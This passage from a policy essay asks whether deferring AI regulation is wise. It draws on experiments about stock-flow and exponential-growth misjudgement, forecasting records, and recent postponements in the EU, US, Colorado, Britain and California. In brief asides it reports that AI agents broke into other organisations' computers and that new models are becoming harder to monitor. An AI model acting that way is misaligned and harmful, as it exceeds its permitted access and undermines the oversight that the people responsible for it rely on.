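The pairs' improvement could be due to chance, but the groups' improvement was statistically significant. Most of the people who worked alone wrote nothing in their ten minutes. Groups heard different explanations and had to choose between them.

Xie and colleagues have only thin evidence for their view that groups do more than adopt the answer of a member who already knows it. In 15 of the 20 groups, at least one member had been right at the start, and 13 of those groups went on to agree on the right answer. Only two groups found it without such a member. Discussion seems mainly to have spread an answer that somebody already had. That would still be useful to a parliamentary committee if at least one member understood the problem and the others were willing to listen. A real committee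 might do worse, though, because its members have parties and donors to please, unlike the strangers in the study's anonymous chatroom.

The usual account of the error also doesn't fit many of the explanations people wrote. About 21% used the shortcut of matching shapes, while 28% tried to relate emissions to removal but got the relationship wrong. Warning people against the shortcut would probably not have helped the second group.

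### Does the error make people want to wait?

People may prefer waiting for many other reasons, such as doubting that the danger is real, caring less about the distant future or thinking the proposed rules too expensive. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested that much of the complacency about climate change comes from misunderstanding stocks and delays, but the 2002 experiments didn't compare students' answers with their views on policy.

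Xie and colleagues measured both how people did on the task and which climate policy they preferred. Before and after the task, they asked people whether society should wait until it is sure that climate change is a problem, take cheap and gradual action, or take significant action now. Getting the task right did not significantly predict what people preferred afterwards (p = 0.066). But at the start, about 69% already wanted significant action, the rest wanted gradual action, and nobody wanted to wait, so the experiment could not test whether the error leads people to prefer waiting.

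Two other results are suggestive. After the task, 81% of participants wanted significant action, about 12 percentage points more than before. Thinking about accumulation might have made people less patient, but the increase was not limited to those who got the answer right, and there was no comparison group that skipped the task. Support for regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant was also one of three characteristics that predicted how well people did at first, but together the three predicted little better than chance. Even if the link is real, it could exist because people who already support regulation have thought more about the climate, not because their understanding made them favour action.

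Sewell and colleagues came closer to testing the cause, because they decided at random who would learn about the delays. Players ran a simulated economy for 250 turns and tried to at least double its size. On each turn, they set a growth target between −5% and 5%. Growth produced emissions, the emissions accumulated, and the resulting warming slowly reduced growth. On each turn, the size of the economy changed by

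growth target − α × warming × size of the economy

where α determines how much damage the warming does. Once the damage was greater than the highest target a player could set, the economy would shrink whatever the player did.

Half the players learned at the start that emissions would harm growth after a long delay, and that the harm would then be hard to reverse. The others could see the economy, the carbon dioxide and the temperature after every turn, but had to work out the connections for themselves. They set high targets, grew quickly and then watched the economy decline. The informed players set lower targets and grew steadily. Their strategy was close to the best possible one, which kept the target at about 2.25% for most of the game.

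The result appeared with 100 Australian students and again with 112 American adults. It also appeared when the game was about bacteria instead of the economy, so the players' opinions on climate change can't explain it. These players had 250 rounds of feedback and still waited too long, which suggests that experience alone doesn't teach people to act in time when the effects of their choices are delayed.

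Besides explaining the system, however, the instructions advised players to keep carbon dioxide from rising too high, so some may have just followed the advice. Sewell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The players also knew that harm was coming, whereas a government deciding whether to defer rules often doesn't. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people take more care when told about delays and irreversible damage, but it doesn't show that failing a bathtub task makes anyone oppose regulation.

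Even if the error makes waiting more popular, that wouldn't refute the case for deferral. Rinehart's argument rests on the value of keeping options open, and someone who understands accumulation perfectly could accept it. Stock-flow failure can also mislead people about the burden of regulation. Rules also accumulate, and the Deloitte survey that Thierer cites suggests that governments seldom revise them. A government that halves the number of rules it adds each year will still have more rules every year unless it repeals at least as many as it adds. People who overlook this may underestimate the eventual burden of early regulation.

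### From the climate to AI

No one appears to have published such an experiment about AI. The closest evidence comes from climate change, where scientists can measure both the stock and the flows. For AI, nobody has good figures for most of the stocks that matter, such as the number of offices that could no longer work without a particular system. Even a legislator who understands accumulation perfectly would have to guess how fast that number is growing and whether anything reduces it.

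A simple experiment could test whether stock-flow failure partly explains why waiting appeals to people. Researchers could describe two AI harms, one that disappears soon after its source stops and one that remains for years, and ask people whether new rules for each could wait. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would first practise working out how the water level in a bathtub changes. If the practice made them less willing to wait on the lasting harm but not on the short-lived one, that would be good evidence for this explanation. If it made them less willing to wait on both, it might just have made them more anxious about AI.

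## Do people misjudge fast growth and delayed effects?

Like stock-flow failure, two other errors can make waiting look safer than it is. People tend to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor in each period, which psychologists call exponential growth bias, and they handle delays badly even when they know about them.

### A pollution index

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be after five more years. The index was growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the answer was about 22,000. Someone who kept adding the latest increase of 93 would have said 613. In such experiments, Wagenaar and Sagaria often found that two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential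 growth to them beforehand did not help.

Paying people for accurate answers doesn't remove exponential-growth bias. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accuracy and estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether. Showing participants a simple graph made no difference.

The scale of a graph can affect whether people underestimate or overestimate fast growth. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants underestimated future growth on an ordinary scale but overestimated it on a logarithmic one, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. An official who has seen only one kind of chart may therefore expect too little growth or too much, depending on the scale.

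### The coronavirus in March 2020

In the second half of March 2020, early in the pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online experiments with Americans to test whether the bias affects what people want governments to do (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020).

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

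In the second experiment, half the participants first read a short reminder that cases were doubling every three days. They supported social distancing more than the others did (p = 0.019), but the reminder had also given them alarming news that the others had not received. The third experiment avoided this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Everyone then forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead, half of them in three-day steps. Those who used the steps gave final estimates 173% higher than the others did, and were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). This is fairly good evidence that exponential growth bias makes people less willing to act early, though the steps may also have made participants think about the epidemic for longer.

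Five doublings in the 15 days after 26 March would have multiplied confirmed US cases by 32. Cases rose only about sixfold, partly because people were staying at home, so a forecast based on the doubling time would have been about five times too high. Correcting the bias improves a forecast only while growth continues at the same rate.

People also undervalue slowing the growth down. If 1,000 cases double every three days, they become about a million in 30 days, but if they double every six days, they become 32,000. The slower pace prevents about 97% of the cases. In the experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants forecast a fast and a slow epidemic and estimated how many cases the slower pace would prevent. Depending on how researchers asked the question, 66% or 76% of participants gave an estimate smaller than the difference between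 their own two forecasts. A modest early measure may therefore look less useful than it is, even to someone who forecasts the epidemic well.

### Meikle's experiments on AI

Nathan Meikle of the University of Kansas and his co-author Bonner tested judgements about AI directly, in two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the university's announcement, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. Their paper, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), reports that people underestimate what AI can do and resist the unwelcome implications of fast progress, even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. The announcement also quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion.

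*Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle's doctoral dissertation (2018), reports six earlier studies on the same questions. Meikle recruited participants online and paid them between 10 and 30 cents each. In one study, 455 people estimated, without calculating, what a dollar in the bank would grow to. At 50% interest, it would be worth about $3,325 after 20 years. The median error was $3,285, so a typical answer was about $40. People did much better at 10% interest, where only 61% guessed too low.

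In another study, 213 people estimated in September 2017 when computers would be able to do various tasks. According to Meikle, computers had already done four of them, including beating a professional at poker. The median answers for those four were 2020 or 2030, and between 5% and 15% of people said "never". This shows that the participants had not kept up with the news, which is a different failing from misjudging a growth rate.

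Contrary to another of Meikle's expectations, his 388 participants predicted faster progress than AI experts had. They gave even odds that a machine would do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040, while the experts had said 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to pass for a human in conversation, the participants said 2030 and the experts 2040. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered between four and eight years earlier, but it doesn't support the idea that ordinary people always expect AI to advance too slowly.

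The test of whether people accept their own predictions had 802 participants. Half compared computers with humans, and half compared them with chimpanzees. Each participant chose how intelligent computers were by comparison, then how fast computers were improving, from 1% to 250% a year. Meikle calculated what the two answers implied for 50 years ahead. For example, someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, was told that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated their agreement with the conclusion from 1 to 7.

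| Participants | Agreement when computers surpass humans | Agreement when computers surpass chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| All 802 | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| The 318 who chose growth of 50% or more | 4.31 | 4.89 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.024 and p = 0.002) but small, explaining 1% and 3% of the variation in people's ratings. People's average rating of the conclusion about humans was slightly above the middle of the scale, so they did not flatly reject it. Those who doubted it may have had good reason. Someone could believe that computers now improve by half every year but doubt that this rate will continue for 50 years, as Meikle's calculation assumed. It is also hard to say what "600,000 times more intelligent" would mean.

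The two remaining studies varied how pleasant the future sounded. In one, 639 people read predictions about AI in 2060, such as that computers would be able to do most of what humans do today. They agreed less when the prediction ended in something bad, such as mass unemployment, than when it ended in people being free to pursue their passions (3.66 against 4.15, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations). This could be wishful thinking, but people may also have had other reasons to think mass unemployment less likely. The other study, of 909 people, found a similar preference for good news. Meikle had expected faster growth to strengthen this preference, but found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.282).

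The dissertation shows that people are very bad at calculating compound growth in their heads and somewhat reluctant to believe unpleasant forecasts. None of its six studies covered regulation, so they don't show whether either tendency makes people want to delay it.

### The beer game

Delays cause a different kind of mistake. In 1989 John Sterman, who later worked on the bathtub experiments, published results from the beer distribution game, a board game developed at MIT to teach management. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each round represents a week, in which a player receives beer, ships what the next player down the chain has ordered, notes any shortfall and orders more from the player above. Beer arrives several weeks after it is ordered. Each case in storage costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players may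 not talk to each other, and only the shop sees customer demand.

Drinkers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. Demand changes only once, but the players' orders rise far above it. In the 11 teams whose records Sterman analysed, the shop's orders peaked at 15 cases a week on average and the brewery's at 32. The teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a sensible fixed rule. Sterman estimated that players took account of only about a third of the beer they had already ordered. Many players blamed large swings in customer demand that had not happened.

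A simplified version with one shop shows how the mistake works. The shop wants to keep 12 cases of beer in stock, weekly sales have just risen from 4 cases to 8, and deliveries take three weeks. Each week, the impatient shopkeeper orders 8 cases to cover sales, adding any shortfall below 12 or subtracting any surplus. The patient shopkeeper estimates the stock when the new order will arrive, counting beer already on its way and sales until then. He then orders enough to bring that stock to 12. In week 1, the shop has 8 cases and another 8 on their way, but it will sell 24 over the next three weeks. That would leave it 8 cases short, so the patient shopkeeper orders 20 to cover the shortfall and have 12 in stock.

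| Week | Stock, impatient | Order, impatient | Stock, patient | Order, patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The impatient shopkeeper sees the shelves emptying in weeks 2 and 3 and keeps ordering to cover the same shortage. By week 5 the stock is exactly right, but another 36 cases are on their way. The shopkeeper then stops ordering for too long and runs out again in week 12. The patient shopkeeper places one large order at the start and doesn't add to it, even though the shelves empty just as fast for the first three weeks.

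A government could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a law against AI fraud takes a year to start working. Legislators who see fraud still rising after six months may conclude that the law has failed and pass a stricter one, then a third. Overlooking delayed effects can also make them act too late in the first place, if they judge a harm only by the cases that have already surfaced.

In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Ernst Diehl and Sterman (1995) asked participants to manage a firm's inventory while sales fluctuated, and varied the delays and the side effects of their decisions. Performance fell further below the best possible as the delays and side effects grew. In the hardest versions, many participants did worse than they would have by making no adjustments at all. This gives some support to advocates of waiting, because a poor response can be worse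 than none when a decision's effects are delayed and complicated by side effects.

### How accurate have AI forecasters been?

The people in these experiments mostly relied on intuition, whereas forecasters can look up data and calculate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
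|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
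| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five benchmarks, underestimated two others, and overestimated the fifth, SWE-bench Verified. Flaws in that benchmark may partly explain the overestimate. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found flawed tests in at least 82 of its 500 problems, which would make a score far above 84% hard to reach honestly.

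The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half, because many assumed it would double or triple in a year and it grew nearly fivefold. OpenAI raised its rating of the danger that its models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from on such questions. This weakens the case for waiting, since a regulator who waits has to foresee harms rather than benchmark scores. The forecasters also expected public concern to grow much more than it did, so a government that relies on voters to demand rules may act long after the rules become necessary.

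The survey's respondents were atypical. Its organisers found them mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. More cautious groups have made larger errors. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached it in 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) again suggests that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, but that forecast can't be scored yet.

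Experts have also expected change too soon. Meikle recalls asking Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055, which Meikle took to mean that they underestimated technology. In 2026 self-driving cars still cover a tiny share of American miles, so the public's answer may turn out to be closer.

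### Is the growth exponential at all?

Calling an estimate biased assumes that we know the true curve. METR's measurements of the tasks that AI agents can complete have fitted exponential growth well, but an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, looks almost the same in its early stages. It follows the formula

size = K/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ)

where K is the level at which growth ends and n is the number of doubling times since the midpoint, negative before it. Four doubling times before the midpoint, the sigmoid is only 6% below an exponential that started out with it. Four doubling times after the midpoint, the exponential is 17 times as high.

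In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing. They also proposed that AI progress is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for training them to reason step by step. In their view, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive in time to replace exhausted ones.

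Newer models have overtaken the simple sigmoid curve that Ge and colleagues used. A sigmoid levels off at twice its midpoint height. The curve's midpoint was in mid-2025, when the best models managed tasks of roughly two hours, so it should have flattened at around four hours. In 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. But Ge and colleagues said that they were not making a forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and the curve's failure doesn't refute that. Growth may still level off, and we cannot determine when from past data alone.

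### From a biased feeling to a policy

Legislators probably share these biases. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) treat exponential growth bias as a problem among policymakers as well as consumers. If an official defers a rule only because the harm seems small and slow, the experiments are a good reason to discount that impression.

These findings are a much weaker reason to reject a reasoned case for waiting, such as Rinehart's. Someone who has calculated the growth and allowed for the response delay is no longer using the intuition that Wagenaar and Sagaria tested. A critic would need evidence about the harm and the rule to answer such a case, because a conclusion can be correct even if many people reach it for bad reasons.

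Both sides can argue from bias. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a 2026 essay, argues that evolved habits of mind lead AI ethics to treat too many developments as pressing moral problems, though it calls its own case indirect and circumstantial. Exponential growth bias can also make people too willing to regulate. If the benefits of a medical AI system grew by 50% a year, most people would badly underestimate how much benefit patients would lose from a ten-year delay, just as Meikle's participants underestimated the growth of the dollar in the bank.

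## What happened where AI rules were postponed?

Since 2024, several governments have postponed AI rules or tried to stop others from making them. They gave their reasons publicly, so we can check whether they relied on harms being reversible, who was supposed to learn something during the delay, and whether anyone learned anything.

| Place | What the government put off | Main reason | Who was to learn what | Next date |
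|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties on high-risk AI systems | Standards and national regulators weren't ready | Companies and regulators, how to apply the rules | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| United States | Binding federal rules, while trying to block state ones | Differing state laws would slow AI companies | Nobody, until companies agreed in 2026 to hire auditors | 31 January 2027, for voluntary steps |
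| Colorado | Its law against discrimination by AI | Lawmakers couldn't agree on amendments | A working group, which duties were practical | 1 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | A bill on the most powerful models | Ministers wanted a broader bill | Nobody in particular | None |

These governments mostly objected to the cost of the rules or said the rules weren't ready. None argued mainly that people could correct the harms later.

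### The European Union waits for standards

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on high-risk AI systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers, and a year later for AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days before the first deadline, delayed the start by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for products.

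The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals why the rules were postponed. It says that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late, so keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. It also says that the delay was not meant to reduce protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. But its justification for the delay does not explain what would protect people in the meantime, or claim that anyone could repair the harm afterwards.

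The standards really were late. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. A presentation from the Council of the EU puts the second deadline in August 2026, which they also missed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that in October 2025 the two bodies allowed drafts to skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management, on 30 July 2026. The rest were still unfinished in October 2026.

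Companies could have complied without the standards, but some would have had to rebuild their systems once the standards came out. Such sunk costs are also a reason to wait in Pindyck's models, but there the government is unsure how much harm it faces, while the EU was unsure how companies should comply. Avoiding the rebuilding is a reasonable argument for a short delay, but the argument would be just as strong if the harms were permanent.

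Lobbying may also have contributed to the EU's delay. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions press reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules. Some critics of the AI Act are also dissatisfied with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing it.

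### What the EU has learned so far

The delay has given officials time to write guidance. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk but has since published a draft, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is also collecting comments on a form for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights, and has invited organisations to try it. The rules will probably work better because of this preparation.

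There is no evidence yet that regulators have learned anything from the delay about the harm that high-risk systems do. The delay had lasted only four months by December 2026, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove much. Legislators expected experience with the parts of the AI Act already in force to help with the rest. But those parts mostly cover banned practices, general-purpose models and labelling, so regulators can learn little from them about whether, for example, a hiring system treats applicants fairly.

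The EU also postponed one of its better tools for learning, the regulatory sandbox for supervised trials. Each member state was supposed to have one by August 2026 but now has until August 2027. The standards bodies could also be more open about their work, an issue the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised with the Commission in November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

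Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports restricting the most dangerous uses of AI first, and the EU is now doing nearly the reverse. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies already have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, while the duties for hiring and credit systems have been postponed. But the EU banned the uses it considered worst, such as social scoring, in February 2025, and its privacy and discrimination laws still apply to the uses it didn't ban.

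### An exemption that outlasts the delay

Some systems that reach the market during the delay may never have to meet the high-risk rules. The AI Act exempts systems already on sale when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

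The original AI Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus gave companies 16 more months to qualify for it. Suppose they release 50 new types of high-risk system a month. The delay then adds 800 exempt types. If companies end the exemption for a fifth of the remaining types each year by significantly redesigning them, about 410 are still exempt three years later. The real numbers could be much lower because AI companies tend to update their products often, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid significant redesigns.

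Legislators can revisit the decision by amending the AI Act again. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to whether the standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates make it harder for the delay to continue indefinitely, but the duties could still begin before the standards are finished, which is the problem the delay was meant to solve.

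Legislators treated sexual deepfakes differently. Starting on 2 December 2026, the same law bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators said the ban was urgently needed and referred to "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms", so in this case they considered how long the harm lasts and treated it as a reason to act.

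### The American moratorium that never began

In 2024 Thierer proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI for a "learning period". The next year the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. A revised version would have made $500 million available for AI projects, but not to states that regulated AI heavily. Opponents said those states could also have lost part of a $42.45 billion broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

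Despite the name of Thierer's proposal, the bill didn't assign any agency to find out what harm AI was doing. Supporters argued mainly that AI companies couldn't cope with 50 sets of rules, and President Trump warned that China would overtake the United States, but neither argument depends on harms being reversible.

The moratorium never took effect, so we can't attribute any innovation or harm to it. States continued to pass laws, with 131 AI laws enacted in 2025 out of 1,134 bills, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants federal rules to override state ones. The group also estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. About 94% of the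 saving is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure is weak evidence of what state laws have actually cost.

### Federal pressure on the states

Congress also declined to put a moratorium in a defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. But only Congress can override a state law, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) notes. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's review and related work at two other agencies had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

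In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". It also opposed a new federal AI regulator, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). This position would rule out the independent agency that Callander suggests.

Thierer told Roll Call that the main objection to the 2025 moratorium had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing". Later bills did offer something. A draft from June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development, but also required the largest developers to publish safety plans and undergo an outside audit every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that both the freeze and the audits would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft was a much better plan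 for learning than the moratorium, because auditors would have had full access to company records and staff.

A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would have barred new state rules for AI developers on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, began rewriting it. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress has not passed either version.

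Advocates of federal rules have found that waiting hurts their cause too. The lawyer Andy Jung said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," because more states pass their own laws. The failure to agree on a federal standard has therefore helped create the differing state laws that supporters of the standard wanted to prevent.

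### The White House accord

Six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Their companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of the board in charge. The accord is voluntary, though Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that its measures could later become law.

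The accord might produce useful evidence, since an auditor could find problems that a company had missed. But the auditors will report to the company's own board, and no law requires the company to publish what they find. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set a common testing method, so regulators may find it hard to compare companies' results.

So far the signatories have mainly agreed on dates. On 3 December they said they would hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a government task force also has 120 days from its creation in early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around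 the beginning of February. Nobody can yet say whether the accord has made AI safer.

### Colorado repeals a law before it starts

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It was meant to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act* recounts that companies and even Governor Jared Polis soon objected that the law went too far. In 2025 lawmakers failed to agree on amendments and postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

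Polis then brought together a working group, which recommended a narrower law. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original law, and the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. A judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general, without ruling that the law was unconstitutional. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* explains that enforcement may have to wait until the court has dealt with xAI's challenge.

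The delay let lawmakers learn which duties businesses found impractical and write a law that more of them could accept. But because the original law never applied, nobody found out how much discrimination it would have prevented or what compliance would have cost.

The new law also removes some of the ways to find out about harm. Colorado dropped the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Companies must instead tell people when they use an automated system, explain a rejection within 30 days, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. These duties could make individual mistakes much easier to notice and correct. The maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

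They are less useful against discrimination that is visible only across many decisions. Suppose a hiring system rejects 240 of 1,000 equally qualified women and 200 of 1,000 such men. It rejects 40 more women than men, but no woman can tell from her own rejection letter whether she is one of the 40. Someone has to compare the totals, and the original law would have given companies a stronger reason to do so.

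We can't conclude that the delay caused Colorado to replace the original law. Polis had doubts from the beginning, and xAI could have sued even if the law had taken effect on time. But an on-time start would have given Colorado about three months of experience with the law before replacing it.

### The British bill that never came

Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the plan in vaguer terms that July but has still not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration. That June, the technology secretary Peter Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year.

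Britain is better placed than most countries to learn while it waits. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested many powerful models, some of them before release. The institute is older than Labour's promise, so this testing isn't a benefit of the delay. Companies give the institute access voluntarily, and Kyle said in late 2024 that the bill would make their agreements binding. Postponing the bill may therefore have made learning harder, though it's difficult to know how much, since companies have often cooperated anyway.

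The British government can introduce an AI bill at any time, but it has not said what evidence would persuade it to do so or set a date for deciding. No published study appears to show that the delay has caused a particular harm in Britain or attracted investment.

### Where the rules went ahead

California also delayed its rules, but only for a year. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, and he asked a group of experts for advice. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53, that September.

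This is the best example of a deferral that produced knowledge. A group of named people had a specific question to answer, and legislators used its report. The group recommended publishing more safety information, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents, and SB 53 includes all three. But the group mostly reviewed existing research, which it could have done with a basic reporting duty already in force. It also found that evidence of some serious risks had grown between its draft and final reports.

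SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they deal with catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. Developers of such models must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not include compulsory audits, which are the subject of Illinois's SB 315.

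There is little evidence of either cost or benefit so far. Companies have published the required documents, but many were already publishing similar ones voluntarily in 2025. Nobody appears to have measured what compliance costs. The state will publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027 at the earliest, without naming companies. The summary may leave out many incidents because the law defines a critical incident narrowly. An intrusion that injured nobody, like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, might not count.

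The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models. These have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could show regulators how often AI agents get out of control, which the postponed rules for hiring and credit systems would not have done. The Commission has not published the answers, and the companies could leave things out, but it can penalise a company for giving false information.

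## Can governments act early and still change course?

When the European Commission asks OpenAI how many safety incidents it has had, it doesn't restrict anything OpenAI makes. Governments can pass many reporting rules like this without first deciding how dangerous AI is. They can also write restrictions that begin only when a model reaches a stated level of danger, or that end on a set date unless legislators renew them.

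### Rules that produce evidence

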